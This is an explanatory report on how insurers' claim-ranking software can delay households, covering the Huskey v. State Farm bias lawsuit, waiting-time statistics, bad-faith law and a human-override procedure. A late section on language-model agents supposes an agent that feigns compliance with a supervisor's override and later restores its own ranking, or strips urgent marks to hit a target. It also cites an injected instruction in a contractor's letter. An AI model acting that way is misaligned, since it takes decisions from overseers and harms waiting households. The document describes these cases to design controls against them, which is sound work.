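In the leading American case on how an insurer sorts claims, as opposed to refusing them, the plaintiffs blame the company's system and say little about individual staff. Jacqueline Huskey sued State Farm, the largest US home insurer, in a federal court in Illinois in December 2022, and Riian Wynn joined the case the following March. Huskey and Wynn (2023) allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* that State Farm's software subjects claims from Black homeowners to more scrutiny than claims from white homeowners. No court has found the allegations true.

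Hail damaged Huskey's roof on 12 June 2021. She says she filed a claim promptly but heard nothing until 22 July, and that the adjuster who came in August declined to inspect the outside of the roof. Nearly four months after she filed, State Farm agreed to pay for internal repairs only. By then, she says, the leaking roof had damaged her kitchen and two bathrooms.

By Wynn's account, a storm in March 2022 blew the roof membrane off her townhouse and the three attached to it. She and a white neighbour, also insured by State Farm, filed claims on the same day for similar damage. According to the complaint, State Farm asked Wynn for documents, estimates and inspections that it didn't require from her neighbour. Her claim took about three months longer, and State Farm covered less of her repairs.

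To show that these were not isolated cases, the plaintiffs rely on a 2021 YouGov survey of 799 State Farm policyholders in six Midwestern states.

| Reported experience | White respondents (648) | Black respondents (151) |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer paid within a month | 39% | 30% |
| Insurer asked for more paperwork | 46% | 64% |
| Three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% |

The paperwork result is the strongest. If the respondents were a simple random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 9 to 27 points for that 18-point gap and about 1 to 17 points for the gap in prompt payment. The measure of contacts is weaker because the complaint compares "one-to-three" contacts with "three or more", which overlap at three. The complaint also puts the probability of such a gap arising by chance at under 10%, while researchers usually require less than 5%.

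In their complaint, the plaintiffs say State Farm uses algorithms to separate simple "low touch" or "no touch" claims, which it pays quickly, from "high touch" claims that might be fraudulent or complex. This sorting also affects how long a household waits. The plaintiffs argue that the tools assign tasks and automate messages, which leaves handlers less discretion, and that staff treat flagged claimants with more suspicion. They believe the tools use information that stands in for race or were trained on biased records. They name Salesforce and Duck Creek as software companies whose products State Farm may have used for these tasks.

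State Farm denies the allegations. On the day of the original filing, it told Courthouse News that it was committed to treating all customers fairly and to "paying what we owe, promptly and courteously".

### What the court decided

State Farm asked the court to dismiss the case, but Judge Virginia Kendall allowed the main claim to continue, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023). The Fair Housing Act bans racial discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home. She held that home insurance was such a service because lenders require it, and that it remained one after the buyer moved in. The appeal court for the region had never applied this provision to claims handling.

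The plaintiffs claim disparate impact, meaning that a policy harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. They had to identify a disparity, a specific policy and a causal link between them. The judge accepted the survey as evidence of the disparity, the decision to use algorithms as the policy, and the known tendency of such tools towards bias as a plausible link. At this stage she had to assume the factual allegations were true. State Farm objected that the survey might not have controlled for influences other than race, but she left that argument for later.

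The judge dismissed three other parts of the case. The plaintiffs hadn't shown that State Farm's delay made their homes unavailable to them, as one provision requires. Under a binding precedent, another provision, on financial assistance for housing, doesn't cover insurers. Huskey could not seek an order changing State Farm's future conduct because she was no longer a customer.

State Farm also argued that a federal law protecting state insurance regulation blocked the case. The judge saw no conflict, since Illinois already requires prompt and fair settlement of claims, but she left State Farm free to raise the argument again. State Farm has said it would defend its policy by arguing that it has a sufficient, non-discriminatory business reason.

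The case has moved slowly since then. According to the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a magistrate judge noted in February 2024 that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He ordered the parties to identify the tools before requesting large numbers of documents about them. The plaintiffs had also demanded information from seven outside companies, including Salesforce and Duck Creek, but another magistrate judge put those demands on hold that April.

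In January 2025, the judge granted State Farm a protective order and refused most of the plaintiffs' request for more evidence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Notification of Docket Entry* (2025). He left open the possibility of revisiting the protective order. The Clearinghouse reports that the parties were still exchanging evidence on 19 February 2026.

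Bailey reports in *Insurance AI Under Fire for Alleged Racial Bias* that a federal judge declined to dismiss the case in March 2026. The Clearinghouse summary records only one motion to dismiss, which Judge Kendall decided in September 2023, and State Farm filed its answer to the complaint the following month. A second ruling would be unusual, so Bailey may have misdated the first.

Human oversight could help State Farm's defence. If handlers rather than software decided how closely to examine each claim, the plaintiffs would find it harder to attribute the gaps to one policy, and could find it harder to sue as a group. In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together, partly because local managers had decided pay and promotions at their own discretion.

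Other plaintiffs have made similar accusations against State Farm. A property company alleges that the insurer presumes claims from mostly Black postal districts in Illinois are fraudulent. A judge refused to decide that case in State Farm's favour without a trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Farm Loses Bid to End Insured's Discrimination Claims* (2024). *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination* (Romero, 2025) describes a later suit in Alabama over allegedly discriminatory algorithms.

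### How to measure unequal waiting

An insurer can measure waiting times much better than a survey can, because it has the date of every contact and payment. With 10,000 claims from each group, the margin of error on a gap like the one in prompt payment would be little more than one percentage point.

Time to first contact mostly reflects the queue, because it ends before the household has had to send anything more. Time to payment also includes waits for contractors, documents and disputes. Huskey says she waited about 40 days for first contact, and her roof claim was still unresolved 21 months after the storm. An analysis of paid claims alone would omit her roof claim, so the insurer should count an open claim as having waited at least until the day of the analysis.

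The comparison also has to be between similar losses. Suppose burst-pipe claims take 20 days to pay and flood claims take 60, whoever makes them. If floods account for 30% of one group's claims and 60% of another's, and burst pipes for the rest, the groups wait an average of 32 and 44 days, although the insurer treats them alike. Comparing claims of the same type, size, region and week would remove this gap.

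Some statistical adjustments can hide a real difference in how long two groups wait. Suppose the groups have identical losses, but the software sends 20% of one and 40% of the other for close scrutiny, which raises the wait from 20 days to 60. The average waits are 28 and 36 days. If an analyst compares scrutinised claims only with other scrutinised claims, the eight-day gap disappears, because the software treated the groups unequally when it selected claims for scrutiny. The analyst should therefore adjust for the facts of the loss, but not for the software's own score or route.

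Insurers may not record a customer's race. Huskey and Wynn suggest testing for gaps by neighbourhood or by inferred demographics, which they describe as a standard approach. Mistakes in the inference tend to make a real gap look smaller.

Even a careful comparison cannot prove that the software caused the gap. Handlers may have treated people differently after the software sorted the claims, or one group may have had damage that the records don't describe. Wynn's comparison with her neighbour rules out differences in the storm and the filing date, but it covers only one pair of homes. A group comparison can't identify which households would have been paid sooner. The complaint's proposed class includes Black claimants who waited over a month, faced extra paperwork or had at least three contacts. That describes 134 of the 151 Black respondents, but at least 61% of the white respondents would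 have met the same criteria, apart from race, because State Farm had not paid them within a month.

An insurer could look for the cause by comparing claims just above the threshold for scrutiny with claims just below it. These should be nearly alike except for the flag, so the difference in their waits measures the delay the flag causes. In the example, the flag adds 40 days, and one group's claims are flagged 20 percentage points more often, which accounts for the whole eight-day gap.

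Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, recommends documenting every step from the data to the use of the output, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI's Racial Bias Claims Tested in Court as US Regulations Lag* (2025). He and his colleagues found that the US tax authority's algorithm made Black taxpayers three to five times more likely to face an audit in certain situations. The authority later acknowledged a disparity and said it was changing how it selects returns. An audit, like a fraud referral, is a decision about whom to examine closely, so the same method should work on claims.

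The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a lending case in which the judge held that a statistical gap was not enough without a causal link to a specific policy.

### When AI becomes evidence of bad faith

American law gives policyholders a stronger remedy than an ordinary contract claim when an insurer acts in bad faith, broadly by refusing or delaying payment unreasonably. The insurer may then owe more than the policy promised, including punitive damages in some states. Illinois's statute expressly covers vexatious and unreasonable delay in settling a claim, so a badly ordered queue could contribute to liability there even if the insurer eventually pays in full.

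Using software isn't bad faith in itself. LGWM's *AI Claims Handling and Bad Faith Litigation* quotes a 1984 Alabama ruling that an insurer should not face a penalty merely for computerising its claims system when a claim goes wrong unintentionally. An insurer is harder to excuse when it deliberately chose the setting that caused the harm. In *Strawn v. Farmers* (2013), policyholders showed that a program automatically rejected medical costs above the 80th percentile. By definition, about a fifth of the charges used to set such a limit will exceed it, however reasonable they are. The Oregon Supreme Court allowed an award that included $9 million in punitive damages, according to Inside Global Tech's *What Happens When a Computer Denies Your Insurance Coverage Claim* (2019).

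That case was about payment, but a plaintiff could challenge a queue's settings in a similar way. If an insurer knew that its model missed one urgent claim in five and raised the threshold anyway to suit its staffing, the setting would be better evidence of bad faith than any single handler's mistake.

Policyholders' lawyers want to see how insurers' AI works. Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling* advises them to ask for training data, because software designed to optimise payouts may support a claim of bad faith. Houston Harbaugh's *Insurance Coverage and Bad Faith* predicts demands for information on how an insurer developed, trained, validated and deployed its AI.

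Courts have granted plaintiffs only part of what they ask for. In the UnitedHealth case, the insurer had to hand over records on governance and training but could keep the tool's code, data and built-in medical guidelines private, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *AI in Insurance Coverage Decisions*. By the same reasoning, an insurer might have to disclose its written policy on thresholds but not its model's numerical weights.

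Documents from one case may also reach plaintiffs in another. Rabb (2026) reported in *State Farm Must Give Up Trade Secrets in Claims Lawsuits* that Alabama's Supreme Court had allowed lawyers in similar cases to share State Farm's confidential claims procedures, though recipients must obey the court's protective order. The dispute concerned how the insurer revises damage estimates, but procedures for ranking claims could raise the same issue.

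The insurer needs records of its own to defend a ranking. The National Law Review (2026) carried lawyers' advice that using AI to deny a claim could be evidence of bad faith if the denial was wrong and no human had verified it. For the man in house C, the insurer would need to show:

- what it knew about his oxygen and power supply on each day, and whether the software received those facts
- which version of the model ranked him, with what definition of urgency and what threshold
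- where he was in the queue each day, and which claims were ahead of him
- who looked at his file or the list, what they could see, and why they changed or kept his place
- why the insurer chose that definition, and what its tests had found about missed urgent claims

The insurer has to save this information at the time, because software may re-rank the queue every hour and overwrite the old order, and nobody can reproduce a score from last year if the insurer has deleted that version of the model. These records can hurt the insurer, for instance by showing that a supervisor approved 300 places in the queue in six minutes. But without them, the insurer can't show that the supervisor did any more than that.

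### Executives who must answer to a regulator

Britain and Australia make it harder to blame only the supervisor, because both require insurers to name senior people who are responsible for parts of the business.

Britain extended its Senior Managers and Certification Regime to insurers in December 2018. The regime has no senior role specifically for claims, but larger insurers must give a senior manager overall responsibility for each activity, including claims. If the insurer breaks a rule, such as the duty to handle claims promptly and fairly, the regulator can act against the responsible manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulator has to prove that failure, so the insurer's breach alone isn't enough.

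Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to insurers since March 2025. Under it, general insurers must make an executive accountable for claims handling. That executive must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of financial services law, which requires insurers to handle claims efficiently, honestly and fairly. An executive who fails to take those steps can lose deferred bonus pay, and regulators can disqualify them.

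Under either regime, an executive who had received reports of missed urgent claims and left one person to check 300 files would have difficulty showing that they had taken reasonable steps. One who had never asked for such reports might have almost as much difficulty.

Neither regime compensates the household. A British policyholder harmed by a delay can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the insurer, but not the manager, to pay.

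### What a supplier's contract can shift

An insurer that buys its ranking software can make the supplier share the cost of a failure. The contract may include an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse the insurer for certain losses, but suppliers commonly cap the amount.

Suppose a faulty update removes the vulnerability flag from 60 claims, and the insurer owes each household £10,000 for the resulting delay, or £600,000 in total. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees of £200,000, the insurer bears at least £400,000. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the insurer may bear all of it. The households can claim the same amount from the insurer in every case, because they never agreed to the cap. European supervisors also hold that an insurer keeps its regulatory duties when it buys a system from a supplier.

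The supplier may also deny that the failure was its fault. ALTIS, for example, lets the insurer set the loss at which a claim counts as severe. If an insurer sets that figure too high, the supplier can reply that the software worked as instructed. The insurer could answer that it relied on the supplier's recommended setting, so the contract needs to state who chose each setting.

A contract between two companies doesn't necessarily protect the supplier from claims by people who aren't party to it. Wiessner (2026) reported in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* that the software company Workday must face claims that its tools unlawfully screened out applicants at other companies. That case is about hiring, and an insurance claimant would need a law that applies to the supplier as well as the insurer. Huskey and Wynn sued only State Farm and sought information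 from the software companies as witnesses.

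## How can an insurer make the human's final say real?

Several people could have helped the man in house C, but no rule required any of them to ask about him by a particular day. An insurer can fix this by setting out in advance who makes each decision, how soon they must make it, and what happens to the claim in the meantime. This procedure draws on the evidence about missed claims, deference and overrides. Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure in a claims department, so its costs are worked estimates.

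### One procedure, step by step

The claims executive first signs a one-page definition of "urgent", based on the household's situation, such as having no safe place to sleep, rather than the likely size of the payment. The page also sets the threshold for a flag and the share of urgent claims that the insurer is prepared to miss. The signature expires after six months, so an executive has to look at the results before renewing it.

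The software then ranks the queue. Beside each claim it displays the facts that affected the score most, a confidence figure, and any important fact that is missing. A supervisor can check "water 10 cm deep" with a phone call, but can do little with a score of 0.10 alone. A blank answer about medical equipment should appear as "not asked", because software that treats a blank as "no" would rank house C as an ordinary shallow flood. Richardson and colleagues, in their sketch of a claims agent, also propose logs of the rules, models and data sources behind each recommendation.

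Fixed rules put some claims ahead of the ranked queue, whatever their score. The supervisor then reviews every claim that is about to lose an urgent mark, the claims with the least certain scores, and a random sample of unflagged claims. In the worked example, a queue of 300 contains six missed urgent claims, three of which are among the 30 with the least certain scores. Reading those 30 takes two hours at four minutes each.

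A supervisor who overrides the ranking picks a reason from a short list (new fact, wrong data, deadline, suspected fault) and adds a line of explanation if necessary. Accepting the ranking of a reviewed file should also require a reason and take as many clicks as overriding it, because people let more errors through when disagreeing is more work.

A handler who still thinks the supervisor is wrong, or a claimant who wants to know why nobody has called, can take the dispute to a named claims manager, who must answer by the end of the next working day. Until then, the claim keeps the higher of the two disputed places in the queue, because placing an urgent claim too low does more harm than placing a routine one too high. On the figures used earlier to test overrides, the first mistake costs households £320 overall and the second costs them £40.

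Once a month, someone from outside the team reads a sample of finished claims and checks whether each waited too long, given what the insurer knew at the time. Software companies review fault reports in a similar way. *Triage in Software Engineering* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 234 papers and describes a cycle that ends with a postmortem on resolved cases. It also describes "bug tossing", in which teams delay a repair by passing the report around until it reaches someone who can fix it. An insurer can easily count how often staff reassign each claim. A rise suggests that the software has got worse at routing claims, but the count can't be used to judge the order in which it ranks them.

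### Four events, and what happens if nobody responds

| Event | Who proposes | Who decides | Who must be told | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine re-ranking | The software | The software, within the signed definition; the supervisor can change any place | The supervisor, about every claim that would lose an urgent mark | The new order stands, but no claim loses an urgent mark |
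| Fraud flag that slows a claim | The software or a handler | A fraud investigator who has read the file | The handler at once; the claimant, that the insurer needs more time and when it will reply | After two working days, the claim returns to its old place |
| Change to the weights or threshold | An analyst or the supplier | The claims executive | Supervisors and handlers, before the change | The old settings stay |
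| System fault | Anyone who notices it, or an automatic monitor | The supervisor on duty can stop the ranking; only the executive can restart it | Handlers, the supplier and the executive; later, any household that lost time | After one hour, the queue switches to a simple order |

The re-ranking row gives the human a veto, because urgent claims would wait longer if every new order needed approval. The other defaults are stricter because treating the human's silence as approval in those cases could hurt someone who has no way of noticing.

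Returning a fraud-flagged claim to its place in the queue risks little money, because the insurer hasn't paid it yet and the handler can refer it again with better evidence. Emergency drying should continue throughout, since most damage gets worse while an investigator reviews the claim.

A supplier's update counts as a change to the weights even if the supplier calls it maintenance. Otherwise, the definition the executive signed in January could be out of use by March without anyone deciding to drop it.

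Stopping the software is deliberately easier than restarting it, because stopping it unnecessarily for an afternoon delays some urgent claims by hours, while a fault that removes vulnerability flags can delay them by weeks.

### Claims that move up whatever their score

Three fixed rules cover the cases where a wrong score does most harm:

- The home is unsafe or unusable, for example because it has no power or a wall has moved.
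- The insurer knows that someone there is vulnerable, such as a person who depends on powered equipment.
- A legal deadline is close, in which case only the step that the law requires moves up.

The first two require only the household's word, because asking for proof would use up the days the rule is meant to save. Some people will exaggerate, but putting one routine claim too high in the queue does limited harm. Software may apply a lift at once, but only a person may remove it, as with Iowa's rule on urgent health requests. In Britain, where the law restricts significant automated decisions based on health data, a person could apply the medical lifts, working from a separate list.

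Suppose that in the queue with 9 arrivals a week, the rules catch one of the two urgent claims the model misses in every 100, and also move five routine ones up. The average wait for urgent claims then falls from 2.1 days to 1.5.

The rules help only if somebody asked the household the right questions. They also become less effective as managers add more. If the rules lifted half of all claims up the queue, lifted claims would wait 1.1 days and the rest 11.5, compared with 7.4 for unflagged claims now. After a storm, lifted claims alone could exceed what the team can handle, and the most urgent households would again wait in order of arrival. The insurer should count the lifted claims every week.

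### Finding errors that nobody has reported

**Random samples.** In the worked example, 2 of every 83 unflagged claims are urgent, or 2.4%. The chance that a random sample of n files contains none of them is:

(1 − 0.024)^n

For 50 files this comes to about 30%, so nearly a third of such samples would look perfectly clean. An insurer needs about 123 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the reviewer recognises only 70% of the urgent claims in the sample, the number rises to about 177. (For a single list with six urgent claims among 249 unflagged ones, 97 files are enough, because each file read leaves fewer places for the six to be.)

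A clean sample of 50 is also weak evidence because it is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of up to 5.8%. At that rate, a model that flags eight urgent claims in every 100 would miss almost five others, more than a third of all urgent claims.

Reading 20 random files a week takes 80 minutes and reaches 123 files in just over six weeks, provided that nobody changes the model in between. The purpose is to measure the miss rate, which the reviewer can't do from the doubtful files because the model chose them. Random reading is an inefficient way to rescue households, since the reviewer spends nearly three hours for each missed claim found.

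**Planted test cases** are claim files that the insurer writes, already knowing their correct urgency, and runs through a copy of the software. These files don't depend on old labels, so they can expose an error that the model shares with the insurer's records. Pairs of files that differ in only one detail work well, such as whether a man in the household is on home oxygen, or the postcode. If the oxygen doesn't change the claim's rank, the software isn't taking it into account. If the postcode does change the rank, someone needs to find out why.

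Planted files can also test supervisors, as airports test baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The system should remove each planted file after the review so that handlers don't spend time on it. Some laboratory evidence suggests that the practice improves performance as well as measuring it. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that several ways of trying to stop people missing rare targets failed, but short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped when targets became rare again. The participants were searching pictures, which takes less judgement than reviewing a claim file.

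Writing a realistic file might take half an hour, so 20 would take ten hours. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate of a supervisor's detection rate. If a supervisor spots 16 of them, the true rate could be from about 56% to 94%.

For the random sample, the reviewer reads each file and records "urgent", "routine" or "can't tell" before seeing its score or place in the ranking. The sample should also include a few flagged files, so that reviewers can't infer how the software ranked a file from its presence in the sample. The insurer uses these answers to calculate the independent error rate needed for the review threshold.

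The evidence for this check is mixed. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested, with 199 participants, three ways of making people think before they accepted AI advice, including deciding first. Together these reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, but people disliked the designs that worked best. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and took no longer. Judging first therefore seems to make people more independent, which a measurement needs, but it may not improve their final decisions. That is a reason to use it on a sample of claims rather than on every claim.

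Before a new model goes live, the insurer can run it for a few weeks on the same claims while handlers keep following the old order. Reviewers need to read only the claims that one model flags and the other doesn't, since the rest can't show which model is better. If the models disagree on 30 claims out of 300, the review takes two hours. US bank regulators described a similar comparison for banks' models in 2011 guidance, in which both versions are checked against actual outcomes before the new one replaces the old one.

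The trial can't reveal urgent claims that both models miss, so the insurer still has to keep taking the random sample. It also can't show how households would have fared under the new order, because nobody followed that order.

In an ordinary week, a supervisor with a queue of 300 would read 30 doubtful files, 20 random ones and perhaps five planted ones. That would take about three hours and 40 minutes, plus the time needed to settle disputes and review proposals to remove urgent marks.

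### A storm week

Suppose a larger team can close 100 claims a week and usually receives 90. A storm brings 270 in one week. Ninety are for spoiled food and take a fifth of the work of an average claim, while 180 are for damaged homes and take an average amount. If people handle everything, about 98 claims' worth of work is left at the end of the week. New claims then return to 90 a week, so the team can work through only ten claims' worth of the backlog each week, and clearing it takes nearly ten weeks.

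Letting software pay the valid food claims within an authority limit shortens this to eight weeks. That helps people with spoiled food a great deal but flooded households little, and an insurer that relies on automation alone will still have families waiting two months after a storm. Borrowing enough staff to close another 20 claims a week would clear the remaining backlog in under three weeks.

Now suppose that 54 of the 180 damaged homes are urgent cases. At its usual error rates, the software flags 43 of them along with 13 routine claims, and the team can handle all 56 within the week. The danger is that 11 urgent claims are left waiting among the other 124. That is one in 11, compared with one in 41 in an ordinary week, so checking the unflagged claims is much more worthwhile than usual.

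Software can text all 124 households to ask whether the home is safe, whether the power is on, and whether anyone is ill or relies on medical equipment. The fixed rules then move claims up the queue according to the answers. Staff phone the households that don't reply, because someone without power may also have a dead phone. If half reply, staff have 62 calls to make. At five minutes each, the calls take just over five hours, or one person's working day.

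Acknowledgements, small payments, priority increases and routine re-ranking can therefore run without waiting for a person. People still decide on refusals, fraud holds, disputes and the removal of urgent marks, even if the marks pile up. Nobody should change the weights that week. Raising the threshold for flags would shorten the list without reducing the number of claims that need attention, though managers will be tempted to do it when there are so many flags.

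The supervisor also has to know when to abandon the ranking. A flag shortens the average wait for urgent claims only if flagged claims are urgent more often than unflagged ones. The supervisor can test this by reading 20 claims of each kind, which takes two hours and 40 minutes. If the software is working as usual, about 15 of the flagged claims and two of the unflagged ones will be urgent. If the storm has made the flags unreliable, the two numbers may be nearly equal, and the ranking is then no better than order of arrival.

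The team should also fall back to the simple order if the software stops, a data feed fails, or nobody has time to run the test. This order puts lifted claims first and the rest after them, with each group sorted by date of arrival. Staff can follow it from a printed list, and should practise doing so before they need it. EIOPA already expects insurers to have fall-back plans for their computer systems, though mainly to ensure continuity after a failure or an attack.

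### What the software must do when a person overrules it

A supervisor moves house C to third place at nine o'clock. At ten, the software scores every claim again and puts house C back in 280th place. This can happen because the program sorts by score and has nowhere to store the supervisor's decision, even if nobody designed it to override supervisors.

The override therefore has to be a lock that later rankings can't change. If the system stores only "third place", new claims could still push the house claim down the queue, so the lock should keep it in the urgent group until a handler has acted or a person removes it. EIOPA advises insurers to examine connections between AI systems when they test them. That matters here because a separate fraud model could otherwise remove the claim from the queue and undo the decision.

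The software may record once that it recommended a lower place, with its reasons. This helps the monthly reviewer learn from cases where the software was right. Repeated warnings would put pressure on the supervisor, as the alerts in the Chilean experiment may have done to doctors. A second notice is justified if a new fact arrives, but not if the software only rescores the same facts.

Ordinary ranking software does what its programmers specify. A language-model agent needs more thought, because it can take steps nobody specified. Two developers have published documents on how their models should behave when people correct them.

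*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes how Anthropic intends its general-access Claude models to behave. If a user wants code fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice concerns but should respect the user's wishes. If Anthropic makes a genuine request to pause or stop, Claude should comply and express any disagreement openly, without ignoring or undermining the instruction. In a claims queue, both passages support having the AI follow a human's override and note its objection. Neither passage limits the AI to recording its objection once, so the insurer would have to add that rule.

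The document also tells Claude to treat instructions inside emails and other files as information, not as commands. A claims agent reads such files all day. If a contractor's letter says "rank this claim first", the agent should report the instruction and leave the claim's rank unchanged.

Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) adds that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Under that principle, an agent with the goal of finishing every urgent claim by Friday would have to miss the target rather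 than remove urgent marks to meet it.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a 37-page draft that Microsoft intends for models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The company put it out to public consultation, so the wording may change.

One objection to strict obedience is that the supervisor may be wrong, for instance in moving every claim from one neighbourhood to the bottom of the queue. Anthropic's document lets Claude openly refuse to help with something seriously unethical. If the agent declines and tells the named claims manager, people still make the decision. If it pretends to comply and later restores its own ranking, it takes the decision away from them, and it could do the same to a supervisor who was right.

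These documents describe what developers want, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match. The insurer should therefore enforce the rule through permissions that let the agent write a recommendation but not alter a locked claim. The insurer can test the lock by overriding the agent's ranking of a planted claim, running the ranking a hundred times and checking that the claim hasn't moved.

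### How the procedure compares with published frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 for organisations of every kind. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The signed definition and the named decision-makers belong under "govern", where NIST asks organisations to set out roles for people who oversee AI. Identifying whom a low rank could hurt comes under "map", and the samples and planted cases come under "measure". The power to stop the ranking comes under "manage", where NIST asks for means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that isn't performing as intended, and for monitoring plans that cover appeal and override.

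An insurer could follow all of the NIST framework's guidance and still leave a fraud-flagged claim waiting indefinitely, because the framework doesn't set a default for when nobody responds. It also doesn't specify how many files to sample. The framework is meant for hospitals and banks as well as insurers, so it could hardly be that specific.

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), whose members come from more than 200 jurisdictions, published guidance for supervisors in July 2025, the *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025). According to CMS's *IAIS* (2025), its topics include matching supervision to risk, accountability, security, explainability, fairness and redress. FST reported that the earlier draft covered human oversight under governance.

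The IAIS application paper proposes no new standards at this stage, according to Asia Insurance Review's *IAIS releases final version of its application paper* (2025). IAIS's *Resolution of comments for the consultation on the draft Application Paper* (2025) explains that the association made only a limited number of additions when readers of the draft asked for more content, because it wanted to keep the paper concise and at the usual level of detail. Supervisors can use the paper to ask an insurer who is accountable, but the insurer still has to write its own table of deadlines and defaults.

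The annex to EIOPA's Opinion gives non-binding examples of records for higher-risk systems. They include the reason for using AI, the staff who designed it, how they labelled the data, and what level of performance the insurer considers satisfactory. That performance level corresponds to the miss rate that the executive signs.

The procedure requires more on redress than EIOPA does. EIOPA considers that an insurer's existing complaints process would normally be enough for customers whom an AI system has harmed. That may be true when a claim is wrongly refused, because the insurer can correct the refusal later, but it is less true when a claim is put in the wrong place in the queue. British insurers, for example, generally have eight weeks to give a final response to a complaint, and by then a wet house has usually dried out or rotted. This is why the procedure has a named manager answer the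 next day.

All three bodies accept that controls should fit the size of the risk, so a small insurer can use a much simpler procedure. A team that receives nine claims a week can read every new file in 36 minutes, so it needs no random sample and perhaps no ranking software.
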